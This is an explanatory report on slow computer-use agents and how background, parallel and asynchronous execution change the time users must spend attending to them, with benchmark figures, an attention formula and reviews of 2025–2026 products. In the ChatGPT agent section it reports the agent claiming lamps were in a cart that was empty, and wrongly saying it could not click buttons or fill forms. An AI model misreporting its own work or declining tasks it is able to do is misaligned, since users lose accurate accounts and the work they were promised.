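# Background, parallel and asynchronous execution as a response to slow GUI agents

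## What do background, parallel and asynchronous execution change about a slow agent?

A GUI agent, which many researchers call a computer-use agent, is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface, the windows, buttons and menus that people use. It reads an image of the screen and issues clicks and keystrokes. Because it needs no special connection to a program, it can in principle do whatever a person can do with a mouse and keyboard, such as fill in a form, reformat a document or book a campsite. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an early commercial example.

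Early agents were often slower than their users, and users complained. Developers have worked on speed, but many have also made it possible for users to do something else while they wait. The agent works on a computer in a data centre or in windows that stay out of the user's way, sometimes on several tasks at once. The user no longer has to watch it work, although each action takes as long as before. How much this helps depends on how often the agent succeeds and how long its work takes to check.

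### The agent loop

A GUI agent repeats a short cycle. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which describes the model behind Operator, divides the cycle into perception, reasoning and action. The model receives a screenshot and works out the next step, and the software then clicks, scrolls or types. The cycle repeats with a new screenshot until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the same ability in Claude, calls this the "agent loop".

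Each turn of the loop takes seconds. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action on OSWorld, a standard test of 369 desktop tasks. Most agents then pause before the next screenshot so that a page can load or a menu can open. The length of this pause is a guess, and the official OSWorld scripts set it anywhere from zero to ten seconds. Thirty turns at 6.5 seconds, with a two-second pause in each, take more than four minutes. An agent that takes one action per turn needs three screenshots and three calls to the model to click a text field, type a name and press Enter, while a person looks at the screen once for all three actions.

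In June 2025, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang published *OSWorld-Human*, which they describe as the first study of these delays. An agent needed 12 minutes to double the line spacing of two paragraphs, a job they expect a typical user to finish in under 30 seconds. Agent S2, then the leading open-source agent, took 50 turns and more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder. Across 37 tasks, clicking and typing took about 2% of the time or less. Between 75% and 94% went to calls to a large model, which planned each step and then judged whether the last one had worked. These calls grew slower as a task went on because each request carried the history of all the earlier steps, and a late step could take three times as long as an early one. Even the highest-scoring agents also used 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as the task required.

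Fifteen months later, the best models had largely closed this gap on short tasks. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 56 agent configurations on 50 representative OSWorld tasks, all on the same virtual machine setup. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, averaged 89.5 seconds per task and scored 90.8%. The published human figure is 111.94 seconds, but that is a median over the full set of tasks, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the agent is no longer clearly slower than a person. Much of the gain comes from taking fewer turns. Astra sends several actions at once and averaged about six batches per task. At a higher reasoning setting, limiting it to one action per turn raised its average time from 127 to 183 seconds and did not change its score.

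Other configurations in the same study took from 74 to 752 seconds, and in other studies agents are still about as slow relative to people as before. *ComponentBench* (2026) timed agents on small interface tasks in August 2026 and found that the fastest configuration, built on a small model, took 3.7 times as long as a person, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long. In March, *OSExpert* (2026) reported that agents took roughly 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on complex professional tasks.

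Long jobs also still take a long time to watch, even though agents are now often faster than people at these too. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) collects workflows, such as filing an expense claim across several programs, that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. On a subset of these, Aggarwal and colleagues measured average agent times from about 14 to 80 minutes. Those averages include failed runs, so they make the agents look somewhat better than they are.

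### Four ways to run one errand

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) gives the example of a user ordering an enamel mug on Etsy while booking a campsite on Hipcamp. The campsite booking can illustrate the differences between four terms that are easy to confuse.

In **foreground execution** the agent uses the screen, pointer and keyboard that the user needs. It opens the campsite's page in the user's browser and moves the user's pointer, so anyone who tries to answer an email meanwhile has to compete with it for control. *OpenGCUA* (2026) lists this among the differences between benchmarks and real machines. In a benchmark the agent has the computer to itself, but on a user's computer it cannot count on sole control of the pointer, the keyboard or the active window.

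In **background execution**, the agent works without taking over the user's screen or input controls. Operator did this in a remote browser, but the agent can also run on the user's own device. *Calm Agent* (2026) describes Orvlet, a desktop prototype with an isolated browser that keeps working while a writer edits a manuscript. *AOHP* (2026) similarly gives agents virtual displays on phones.

**Asynchronous execution** lets the user leave while the agent works. The user hands over the campsite booking and hears back when the site is booked or the agent needs an answer. **Parallel execution** means that two or more runs happen at the same time, where a run is one agent's work on one task, from instruction to result. One run can book the campsite while another orders the mug, or several runs can each check a different campsite.

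Any of the last three can occur without the other two:

| The campsite errand | Background | Asynchronous | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent books in a remote browser while the user watches the live view | yes | no | no |
| The agent takes over the user's only laptop, and the user goes to lunch | no | yes | no |
| Two agents search on the user's two laptops, and the user sits watching both | no | no | yes |

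If the user watches an agent work on the one laptop, execution is in the foreground and none of the three applies. Operator's "watch mode" for email and financial sites was a real example of the first row, since OpenAI required close supervision even though the browser was remote. Ordering the mug and booking the campsite in remote browsers while the user goes for a walk combines all three.

### Completion time and attended time

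People who complain that an agent is slow may mean its completion time or its attended time. Completion time runs from giving the agent a task to getting the result. Attended time is the part of that period when the user has to instruct the agent, watch it, answer its questions or check its work. The two are equal when people do a job by hand, which may be why few people distinguish them.

An agent running in the foreground occupies the user for nearly as long as it runs, even if the user does almost nothing. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports on people who worked alongside a web agent called CowPilot. Their interventions were short, 23.9 and 13.8 seconds in the two cases it gives, but they had to monitor the agent continuously to know when to step in. Asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, they gave a neutral average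 rating of 4.05.

If the user turns to something else, background execution reduces attended time to the minutes spent instructing the agent, answering it and checking its work. Completion time stays the same or gets longer, because a user who isn't watching may not answer at once. Operator asked the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and to approve an order before it was submitted. If the login page comes up just as the user starts a 20-minute meeting, a 30-minute booking takes 50 minutes. Running several errands at once can shorten the wait for the whole list, but that gain comes from parallel execution, not background execution.

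### When delegation saves attention

Suppose a booking takes 10 minutes by hand. An agent takes 30 minutes, including 3 that the user spends instructing it and checking its work. If the user watches throughout, attended time is 30 minutes, and delegating is clearly worse than booking by hand. If the user does other work while the agent runs, attended time is 3 minutes. The booking then finishes 20 minutes later than it would by hand but takes 7 fewer minutes of the user's attention.

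That assumes success. Let *p* be the agent's success rate, *c* the time to instruct and check, and *H* the time by hand, and suppose the user redoes every failed booking by hand. Then the expected attended time is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

and delegation saves attention when this is less than *H*, which simplifies to

*p* > *c* / *H*.

Here the threshold is 3/10, or 0.3. At that success rate the user spends 3 minutes on the agent and an average of 7 on repairs, which is as long as the booking would have taken by hand. At 0.9 the total is 4 minutes. For the watched agent, *c* is 30 minutes, so the threshold is 3, which no success rate can reach. The strongest argument for background execution is that the same slow agent, with the same error rate, saves attention if it succeeds more than 30% of the time, though it never could in the foreground.

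*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to office work in general. It tested models from OpenAI and other companies on documents, spreadsheets and similar products from 44 occupations. It also estimated how long a task takes when an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the job personally if it falls short. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average and the review 109, a ratio of 0.27. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the expert's 12.5% of the time, and using it this way was slower than using no AI (a speedup of 0.87). For GPT-5, which graders preferred 39.0% of the time, the speedup was a modest 1.12. The formula adds the model's running time to the total, as though the expert sat waiting. This makes little difference when the model needs about a ninetieth of the human time, but with a GUI agent that takes three times as long as its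 user, the workflow would be slower than no AI even if the agent's work were always good enough.

In OpenAI's own trials of Operator's model, success rates ranged from 0.3, right at the threshold, to 1. The model built a shopping list in a to-do app in 10 of 10 attempts and found a suitable townhouse in 3 of 10. It found a concert hall in London in 3 of 10 attempts with a plain request, and in 8 of 10 when the request spelled out the hours and pointed to the site's search filters. Ten attempts is a small sample, but at these rates, if the search takes 10 minutes by hand, the more detailed request saves an average of 5 minutes of repairs. It is worth writing if the extra detail takes less than 5 minutes to think of.

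Current agents do much better than 0.3 on average. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in November 2026 on tasks across six kinds of platform. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded 68.5% of the time, against 77.3% for people. But those tasks took people only 201 seconds on average. With the same 3 minutes for instructing and checking, the threshold would be about 0.9, which no tested model reached. A short task is often not worth handing over even to a good agent. The tasks most worth handing over take a long time by hand and little time to check, but long tasks are not always quick to check, as the 109-minute reviews in *GDPval* suggest.

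### What the formula leaves out

Interruptions are one thing this estimate leaves out. The 3 minutes cover instructing the agent at the start and checking its work at the end, but it may also stop for a login, a payment and a final approval. If each stop takes a minute of the user's time, including the time to remember where they were in their other work, *c* doubles to 6 and the threshold doubles to 0.6.

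The formula also assumes that the user notices every failure. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an existing error is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *V* is the checking time and *κ* is the average time it takes to find the error. If *κ* is 5 minutes, as in Lijo's illustration, and 2 of the user's 3 minutes go to checking, the user catches only about a third of the errors. With an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, the formula predicts 6 minutes of attended time per booking, but the user will spend about 4 because most failures go unnoticed and nobody redoes them. The time saved therefore looks larger than it should, and about 20 bookings in every 100 are wrong without the user's knowledge. If each of those takes an hour to sort out later, that adds an average of 12 minutes per booking, and booking by hand would have been faster.

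Too much trust makes this worse. In a small experiment, Lijo told an AI model reviewing drafts that they contained errors a tenth as often as they really did. The model then checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment doesn't show whether people would respond as sharply.

Some failures also do more damage than others. Redoing a booking by hand takes 10 minutes only if the failed run changed nothing, and the agent may have already paid for the wrong weekend. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their own estimate also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Graders classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

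Finally, the formula includes the user's attention but not delay. In the example, a successful run takes 30 minutes and a failed one 40, compared with 10 minutes by hand. That delay won't matter when booking a campsite for next summer. But if the last pitch for this weekend may be gone in 15 minutes, the user should book it by hand, however reliable the agent is.

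## How have users reacted to slow agents since 2024?

People who tried OpenAI's Operator in January 2025 complained that it was slow. By the autumn of 2026, people who tried newer agents wrote less about speed and more about logins, permissions and dropped messages.

Nearly all the evidence comes from journalists, paying early adopters and online commenters. They chose their own tasks, usually tried each one once, and often wrote within days of a launch, when a product has most of its bugs. Their accounts show what can go wrong but are a poor guide to how often it does. Many also watched the agent because they planned to write about it, so they sat through delays that other users might have spent on something else.

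### From computer use to Operator

Anthropic released its computer use feature to developers in October 2024 and warned them that it was slow and often made mistakes. Google gave a similar warning two months later when it showed Project Mariner, an experimental Chrome extension. The first version of Mariner worked in the user's open tab, so the user had to leave the browser alone until it finished. Google later moved it to virtual machines. Few members of the public tried either agent, but the newsletter Understanding AI compared Anthropic's with OpenAI's Operator on a grocery order, and Anthropic's did worse.

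Operator reached more people, although OpenAI at first offered it only to subscribers on its most expensive personal plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, of the newsletter thezvi, collected their reactions in its first week. He thought Operator was slower than a person who knows the website, so it was important that it could run in the background and do several tasks at once. One early user, Olivia Moore, gave it a picture of a bill, and it did everything except enter her card details. It also booked her a restaurant table, though her video of the booking plays at four times normal speed.

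A developer who posts as Sully reported that Operator often missed buttons by a few pixels. He thought writing a script was ten times faster and easier than watching it click around. He used it only once, though he expected it to be ten times better within a year. Dean Ball's attempt to book an Amtrak train failed, and others replied that they usually fail on Amtrak's website too.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who had early access to the agent, predicted that within a year many people would use an updated version for ordinary tasks. A commenter named Dilber Washington wanted to bet against him, arguing that working through the screen is inherently slow. He compared the agent to a life-size robot that drives slowly to the toaster every morning, makes toast and brings it back. He thought developers would do better to find out the most popular uses and connect directly to those services. He would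 not trust the agent with anything important, such as booking a flight, and he said unimportant errands would take longer than people have patience for.

The complaint that agents are slow applies only if the user has to wait while they work. Operator could already run in the background, so this complaint was weaker than the complaint that users couldn't trust it. If an agent gets a task wrong one time in eight, for example, running it in the background doesn't fix the errors.

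### ChatGPT agent and its shopping trips

In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with Deep Research, its tool for searching the web and writing reports, to make ChatGPT agent, which ran on its own virtual computer. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, an interview with three of its developers, introduced it as capable of complex tasks lasting up to an hour, and this long running time was part of its appeal, at least for difficult work.

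Reviewers mostly tested ChatGPT Agent on shopping tasks. The Verge asked it for lamps, and Khan, in *I had ChatGPT order me a pizza*, asked for a Margherita. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Agent handles my most annoying tasks* describes a search for a scarce Labubu toy. Understanding AI repeated its earlier grocery order. Isa Fulford, OpenAI's research lead for the product, told Wired about an order of cupcakes, and Futurism's *Double Agent* quotes her remarks.

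| Errand, summer 2025 | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order cupcakes | almost an hour | Fulford preferred it to ordering them herself |
| Find five lamps on Etsy and put them in the cart | 50 minutes | five links, but an empty cart |
| Order a pizza | 6 minutes | ordered |
| Find a particular toy | 6 minutes | in the cart |
| Buy 16 grocery items | stopped by a login after 6 minutes | 15 items in the cart |

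The quick errands were narrow, such as Khan's request for one pizza from one restaurant. For the lamp search, the agent had to compare many listings by price, shipping cost, photographs and seller ratings, and open pages for much of that information. Each extra page required more turns of the agent loop, so an errand that involves a lot of browsing takes far longer than one with a known destination.

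A vague request could also slow the agent down. In Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT Agent to order a pizza to my house*, the reviewer did not say which pizza to buy. The agent quickly found the nearest Domino's, added three pizzas at random, deleted two, and then kept adding and removing others. After it settled on one, it got stuck on the way to the basket while the reviewer watched for another five minutes.

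The 50 minutes are harder to excuse because OpenAI itself had suggested the lamp search as a task. When it finished, the agent reported that it had put five lamps, worth about $825, in the reviewer's Etsy cart, but the cart was empty. The agent had no access to the reviewer's browser or logins, and had possibly filled a cart on its own virtual computer, where the reviewer could not reach it. The Verge compared the product to an intern on the first day, very slow at every task but likely to get most of the job done eventually.

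These times are for a 2025 product. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about a minute and a half for an average desktop task. Those tasks weren't shopping, so we can't infer from the results how long the lamps would take now, but 50 minutes is no longer a reasonable expectation.

### OpenAI's answer to the complaint

OpenAI addressed the agent's slowness before the reviews came out. The day before The Verge tested the agent, Fulford and the product lead, Yash Kumar, privately briefed its reporter. Kumar said that the team cared more about "optimizing for hard tasks" than about delay, and that users aren't meant to sit and watch. Fulford said a user could "kick something off in the background and then come back to it".

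She also said that even 15 minutes or half an hour was a big speed-up compared with doing the work oneself. This is a different argument, that the agent is faster than the user. It is plausible for a research task that would take a person all afternoon, but it fails for the errands in the table. The reviewer pointed out that a person could do many everyday consumer tasks much faster.

Futurism treated the hour-long cupcake order as evidence that the agent could not finish in anything like a reasonable time. An hour does seem absurd for a ten-minute errand, but Fulford did not have to spend it waiting. If she does something else while the agent runs, and the cupcakes are for next week, a faster agent would save her no further attention. As with the campsite booking, she needs only a few minutes to instruct the agent and check the order, whether it runs for 20 minutes or two hours.

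Many reviewers stayed to watch the agent work. Khan watched his pizza order go through, and Android Authority (2025) said the best part of the product was being able to watch. Users who left sometimes lost the conversation. The Verge's reviewer asked the agent to find flowers for a friend in Colorado and joined a call while it worked, as OpenAI intended. After the reviewer left the tab, the conversation disappeared and did not show up in the chat history. When the reviewer asked again, the answer came almost at once, perhaps because the agent had already done the research. On some kinds of website, OpenAI required users to stay on the tab.

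Fulford defended the hour the agent spent ordering cupcakes by saying that leaving the order to it was easier because she didn't want to place it herself. This is a reasonable preference, as people pay others to clean their homes even when they could do it faster themselves. A formula based only on minutes of attention will undervalue an agent that does work its user dislikes.

A reader of thezvi argued the opposite about groceries. Filling a cart is tedious, but the shopper makes one small decision at a time and has little to worry about at the end. If an agent fills the cart, the shopper has to check every item and quantity at once, which the reader expected to be harder and less pleasant than doing the shopping.

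The two views fit different errands. A user can check a box of cupcakes at a glance, but must compare a grocery cart with the list line by line, because nothing in the cart shows that an item is missing. In a June 2025 test by Understanding AI, Operator misread "Bananas (5)" as 15 bananas, left out the Cheerios and added several unrequested items. Even after corrections, it put only 13 of the 16 items in the cart. A few weeks later, ChatGPT agent missed only the onions. But a user who expects one mistake in 16 items still has to check the whole list to find it.

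### Mistakes and requests for help

Reviewers often complained about speed, mistakes and interruptions together. Futurism recalls that users found Operator sluggish and felt it kept asking them for help with things it should have managed alone. Letting users do something else while the agent works resolves only the complaint about speed.

Running Operator in the background would not have prevented the misplaced clicks Sully saw. Another early user told him that the bigger problem was Operator's low intelligence. This user had o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason through problems, write step-by-step instructions for Operator, and got much better results. Better instructions improve the agent's work whether or not the user is watching.

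Interruptions are harder to remove because some prevented mistakes. Mowshowitz reports, from OpenAI's safety documentation, that Operator made errors on 13% of standard tasks when it didn't ask users to approve specific actions. On 5% of tasks, the errors were serious, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Asking for confirmation cut both rates by about 90%, leaving roughly one serious error in 200 tasks. He notes that confirmations also reduce the time saved.

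OpenAI kept this arrangement in its next product. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the company promises that the agent will ask permission before consequential actions and that the user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop it at any point. Removing the permission requests would have made the agent more convenient to leave unattended, but also more dangerous.

In some other cases, the agent asked for help because it could not do the job. When a reviewer at The Verge tried to order flowers, ChatGPT agent listed four useful options, recommended a local florist and offered to help place an order. It then said that it could not open the florist's website without an exact address, that it could not place orders, and finally that it could not click buttons or fill in forms on other sites at all. OpenAI had advertised it as able to do these things. The reviewer complained that the agent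 had taken over the pleasant parts, choosing a bouquet and writing a note, and left the delivery form and the payment to the user.

Running the agent on a separate computer made some of these problems worse. A separate computer leaves the user's screen free, but it starts without the user's logins. That is why the lamps never reached the reviewer's cart, and probably part of why Understanding AI's grocery order stopped at a sign-in page. A slower agent might have needed less help if it had worked in the user's own browser, where the user was already logged in.

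### Muse, from September 2026

Meta released Muse in September 2026. Users message it as they would a person, and it has a computer for carrying out tasks. It can also make phone calls, and users can connect it to their email and bank accounts. A person must approve before it spends money.

Eli Tan, a New York Times reporter, used Meta's AI agent, Muse, constantly for two weeks. In *I Gave My Life Over to Meta’s A.I. Agent*, Tan (2026) describes asking it to call his dental insurer. Muse gave the insurer his member number, answered a security question and waited on hold. Ten minutes later, it phoned Tan and connected him to a representative. He also had it handle his groceries, meetings and fantasy football team, and said it was the most useful AI app he had ever used.

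No agent could have made the hold queue much shorter, so the call was useful only because Muse did the waiting instead of the user. That supports Fulford's argument better than the cupcakes did. Because Muse did this errand by telephone, it is not evidence that GUI agents have become faster.

Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, had Muse search eBay twice a day for vintage electronics. The first list included items in bad condition or of the wrong kind. He told Muse to include only new listings that were available to buy immediately and either new in box or in excellent condition, and from then on it worked perfectly. He says he used to spend 30 minutes on the search at night, and now the results are ready for him after work. He does not say how long Muse takes, which makes no difference to him because he doesn't sit and wait for it. He still chooses what to buy and remains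 unsure about letting an AI make purchases.

Meta's Muse AI is described as "genuinely impressive" in The Week's *Muse* (2026), and the headline of Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse to automate 10 tasks* expresses disbelief at how well it handled everything. Other testers were disappointed, though not by its speed. TechRadar's *I challenged Meta's Muse AI to find me $1,000* reports savings of $35, although a Meta executive had said that Muse could save people $1,000.

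The most detailed list of failures is in The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026), which summarises a test in which a writer gave Muse a family's administrative tasks. Muse sorted an inbox and found an unused subscription, but it could not complete a school form because of a Google login, or read a Girl Scouts discussion because the group used WhatsApp. A membership renewal failed when the payment page timed out. Muse collected a date of birth and part of a Social Security number to book a medical check-up, but could not get past the insurance verification. A birthday party at a trampoline park needed too much human judgement.

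A parent who left these errands to the agent while at work would have come home to find most of them undone. Slowness had little to do with the failures, except perhaps on the payment page. Tan describes two weeks of success in the same month, and the difference probably lies in the type of errand. Phone calls and searches went well, but jobs that required identity checks by several companies did not.

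### Dots, from September to December 2026

OpenAI launched its own always-on agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot works in a browser on a separate cloud computer and connects to over 4,000 apps through plugins. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as taking on "ongoing responsibility". The user sets a goal and defines what the Dot may do alone, and the Dot keeps working between conversations.

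During the launch, an OpenAI employee on stage asked her Dot for an update on the previous night's user testing. It acknowledged the request and went silent for about ten seconds, and when she asked again it replied that it was still checking. She joked that it was having a "slow morning", and The American Bazaar used the remark in its headline, *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026). The delay was much shorter than the 50-minute lamp search, but she was waiting in front of an audience with nothing else to do. A short delay in a conversation can annoy people more than a long one in a job they have left running.

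In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) described testing Dots for a few days before the launch. He liked that his Dot could work with his laptop closed, and it became the main way he used ChatGPT. But he found it "too buggy for me to recommend now". It dropped messages, had trouble with permissions and often could not connect to the browser inside the ChatGPT app. He and the Dot both got confused about whether it should work on its own computer, in that browser or in a separate conversation. He advised most readers to wait a week or two.

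He also found that Dots were still slow at operating some software through the screen. When a Dot wrote in Google Docs through its browser, the edits "practically crawl in", while OpenAI's own document app, built for agents to use directly, had no such lag. Washington had made this argument about Operator in January 2025, suggesting that the agent connect directly to a service if clicking is slow. Dots do much of their work that way, through thousands of connected apps. Their better reception therefore only partly reflects how users feel about GUI agents, because Dots can do many tasks without operating a GUI.

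In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes a smoother first week with his Dot. It began with access to little beyond its own Linux computer and asked for more as his tasks required it. He thought these requests came at a natural pace and did not find them annoying, a clear change from the complaints about Operator. His main frustration was that OpenAI allowed each user only one Dot. Several projects ended up mixed together in one long conversation that he could not search, and he wanted to run them in parallel and follow each separately. OpenAI told him it planned to allow more Dots. Voorhees suspected the company was short of server capacity.

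On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan in Britain and the European Union. The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* was impressed that his Dot had already spotted something he had missed. Muse also found an important email that Radochia had overlooked, and Shipper's Dot warned him that a new flight would clash with a meeting request he had not read. OpenAI's own example, which The American Bazaar repeats, is a Dot that noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it after the user approved.

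Calling an agent slow at a job like this makes little sense, since nobody had handed the job over and started waiting. Even if the Dot took 20 minutes over the invoice, it was still ahead of a user who had forgotten to send it. The risk is that it interrupts the user with things that do not matter, which would take up attention the user never agreed to give.

The change is less obvious to people who already delegate a lot to AI. In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026) says he read OpenAI's announcement several times and struggled to see what was new, since he already used AI to automate recurring tasks and do research. His business partner was enthusiastic immediately. After a few days of use in their business, Hoeijmakers began to see a difference. With his earlier tools, he had always been the one to start the conversation and decide when to return to it.

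## How does a cloud desktop free the user's own computer?

A cloud desktop is a computer or browser that runs in a data centre. The agent operates it, and the user can see its screen over the internet. It is usually a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software on a server. It has its own screen, pointer and disk, so the agent doesn't need the user's. But it starts without the user's logins, files and open tabs, and providing them takes up some of the attention the user would otherwise save.

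### Project Mariner moves out of the user's browser

Google's *Introducing Gemini 2.0* explains that the first version of Project Mariner worked only in the browser's active tab. Jaclyn Konzelmann of Google Labs described testers' reactions in Sequoia Capital's *Google I/O Afterparty*, a podcast recorded a week after Google relaunched Mariner in May 2025. At first they loved seeing the pointer move by itself, but soon they were asking, "Can I please use my browser again?" That request was one of the team's main reasons for moving Mariner to virtual machines. The move was not meant to make it faster. When the host asked how long Mariner would take to order a pizza, Konzelmann gave no figure and said the team wanted to keep improving its speed.

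The new version worked in what Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* page calls "browsers running on virtual machines", and it could handle up to ten tasks at once. It was available only to US subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan, which cost $250 a month according to Android Authority's *You can finally try Google's AI tool that controls your Chrome browser* (2025). Konzelmann told the podcast that she had come back from an errand, given Mariner three tasks and returned to the document she was writing. She was pleased that the tasks were moving along and that she could stop thinking about them, a benefit that measuring only the time saved would miss.

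Google shut Mariner down on 4 May 2026. APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026) reports that Mariner's web page then sent visitors to Gemini Agent, which also uses a remote browser. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) suggests two reasons for the shutdown: agents that work from screenshots need a lot of computing power and can be slow and make mistakes, and interest had shifted to tools such as Claude Code, which can also edit files and write programs.

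Use of ChatGPT agent, which ran on a remote computer too, also fell, from four million paying users a week to under one million within a few months, according to The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI*, which summarises a report in Wired. Reviewers' complaints about mistakes explain the fall at least as well as a dislike of remote computers would, and both companies have kept building agents that work in the cloud.

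### A flight booking, step by step

Google's *How to use Project Mariner* gives the example of booking a flight from San Francisco to Singapore. The user typed the request on Mariner's web page and clicked a button to start. Mariner opened Google Flights on a virtual machine, and the web page showed a live view of the remote browser and a list of the steps. The user could watch, pause or cancel the run, or leave it alone.

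If Mariner needed information, such as whether a morning departure was acceptable, it paused and the task appeared under "Needs attention". The run continued once the user typed an answer. For passwords and card numbers, Mariner could instead ask the user to take over the remote browser through the live view and type the details directly into the airline's page. It was also supposed to ask for confirmation before paying, though Google warned that it might not always do so.

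When the run ended, the user could open the result or play back the steps. The playback showed a blank screen wherever the user had taken over. The first version gave users the whole conversation as a record, which Konzelmann said could get very long. Its users wanted a short summary of what Mariner had done so they could check the work without having watched it.

Mariner could also save a task for reuse, which Pichai (2025), in *Google I/O 2025*, called "teach and repeat". The user recorded the screen while doing the task once and explaining it aloud. Mariner turned the recording into a list of steps that the user could edit and run again on a virtual machine. For a weekly order, that would reduce the time spent giving instructions, but not checking.

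A tutorial for developers, OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026), shows the machinery behind this kind of run. Daytona is a company that rents out sandboxes, which are isolated computers. The agent in the tutorial fills in a conference registration form:

1. The developer's program asks Daytona for a sandbox. Daytona creates one from a saved copy of a Linux computer that already has a desktop and a browser.
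2. The program uploads the form, which until then exists only on the developer's computer.
3. It starts a virtual screen of 1,024 by 768 pixels, along with software that lets a person view and control that screen from elsewhere, and waits two seconds for them to be ready.
4. It starts a video recording and then the agent loop. It sends screenshots to the model and passes the model's clicks and keystrokes to the sandbox, for at most 50 turns.
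5. Once the agent reports that the form is complete, the program downloads the recording and deletes the sandbox so that Daytona doesn't charge for idle time.

### When the user closes the laptop

In OpenAI's tutorial, only the desktop is in the cloud, and the agent loop runs on the developer's own computer. If the developer closes the laptop partway through a task, the sandbox stays on and may keep costing money, but it receives no more actions from the agent.

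Consumer products put the loop in the data centre as well, so a run can continue without the user's computer. For example, Shipper's Dot worked while his laptop was closed. But Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that if a scheduled task starts while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop Gemini from doing something unintended, so Google advises against scheduling anything important or sensitive.

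Closing the laptop ends the live view, and the user can then step in only if they have a phone to hand. A run that then reaches a sign-in page may wait there for hours. Mariner users should look under "Needs attention" on the web page, according to Google's instructions, which mention no alert for this. OpenAI says ChatGPT agent sent a notification to the user's phone when it finished a task.

Users can avoid some of the waiting by signing in and settling the details before they leave. Gemini Agent may ask for more information at the start, and it then shows a plan whose parts the user can confirm or decline. It still asks for approval before it buys something or sends a message, so a user may return to find a booking unfinished.

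Some agents work on the user's own machine instead of a cloud desktop. Sood (2026) reported in *Gemini Spark can now automate your most repetitive desktop tasks* that Google would soon let people send a task from their phone to Gemini Spark, a newer agent, on their Mac. The user can be anywhere, but the Mac presumably has to stay on.

### Logins and blocked sites

The remote browser starts without the user's logins, so the agent has to sign in to the airline's website, which may also require a code from the user's phone. OpenAI designed Operator and ChatGPT agent to hand the browser to the user at this point, as Mariner does. OpenAI says it does not collect what the user types during a takeover, and that Operator took no screenshots while the user was in control.

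ChatGPT agent could skip some logins by using connectors, which gave it read-only access to services such as Gmail without going through the website. It could find a free afternoon in the user's calendar this way, but the user still had to take over and sign in before it could act on the calendar's website.

After the first login, the remote browser usually keeps the site's cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. Gemini Agent saves them for later sessions, so the user may not need to take over for the next booking. Google may also delete them to protect the user's privacy, and then the user has to sign in again. Saved cookies avoid this interruption, but they also give the agent access to the account on days when the user isn't thinking about it.

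CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, are another reason for the user to take over. A browser in a data centre with no history on a site looks more like an automated visitor than the user's own browser does, so moving an agent to the cloud may well trigger more of them. If a site refuses all traffic from data centres, taking over won't help, because the user's clicks still reach the site from the remote machine.

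Google has since tried using the browser where the user is already signed in. Sood (July 2026) reported in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* that Spark could, with permission, use the accounts and saved passwords in the user's own Chrome. This removes most of the logins but gives up much of the separation that Mariner's redesign introduced.

### Missing files and tabs

Someone who wants an agent on a cloud desktop to rename 200 holiday photos has to upload them, download the renamed copies, and delete the originals from the laptop. Spark's Mac version can rename the photos where they are. Sood's other example is a stack of saved invoices that Spark turns into a spreadsheet. A cloud desktop adds uploading and downloading to tasks like these, so it makes more sense for jobs that begin and end on the web.

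Google built a partial remedy for open web pages. Mariner's companion extension could see the tabs in the user's browser, so a user could select a tab with a recipe and ask Mariner to order the ingredients from Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Mariner then opened the same recipe on its virtual machine. This works for a public page, but the virtual machine may not show the same thing if the recipe is behind a subscription or the tab holds a half-completed form.

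### Two carts at the same shop

ChatGPT agent left The Verge's reviewer with an empty Etsy cart, probably because it had filled a separate cart in its own browser. Online shops usually link a cart to a cookie stored in the visitor's browser, even if the visitor hasn't signed in. The agent's browser and the reviewer's would have had different cookies, so Etsy would have treated them as two shoppers. The agent could see five lamps in its cart and report success, while the reviewer opened the same page on a laptop and saw an empty cart.

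Signing in first would probably have prevented the confusion, since shops generally save a signed-in customer's cart to the account and show it on every device. The reviewer could also have paid through the agent's browser if the session was still open. A guest cart might not last, because ChatGPT agent kept cookies only as long as each website allowed, and clearing the agent's browsing data would have deleted the link to the cart.

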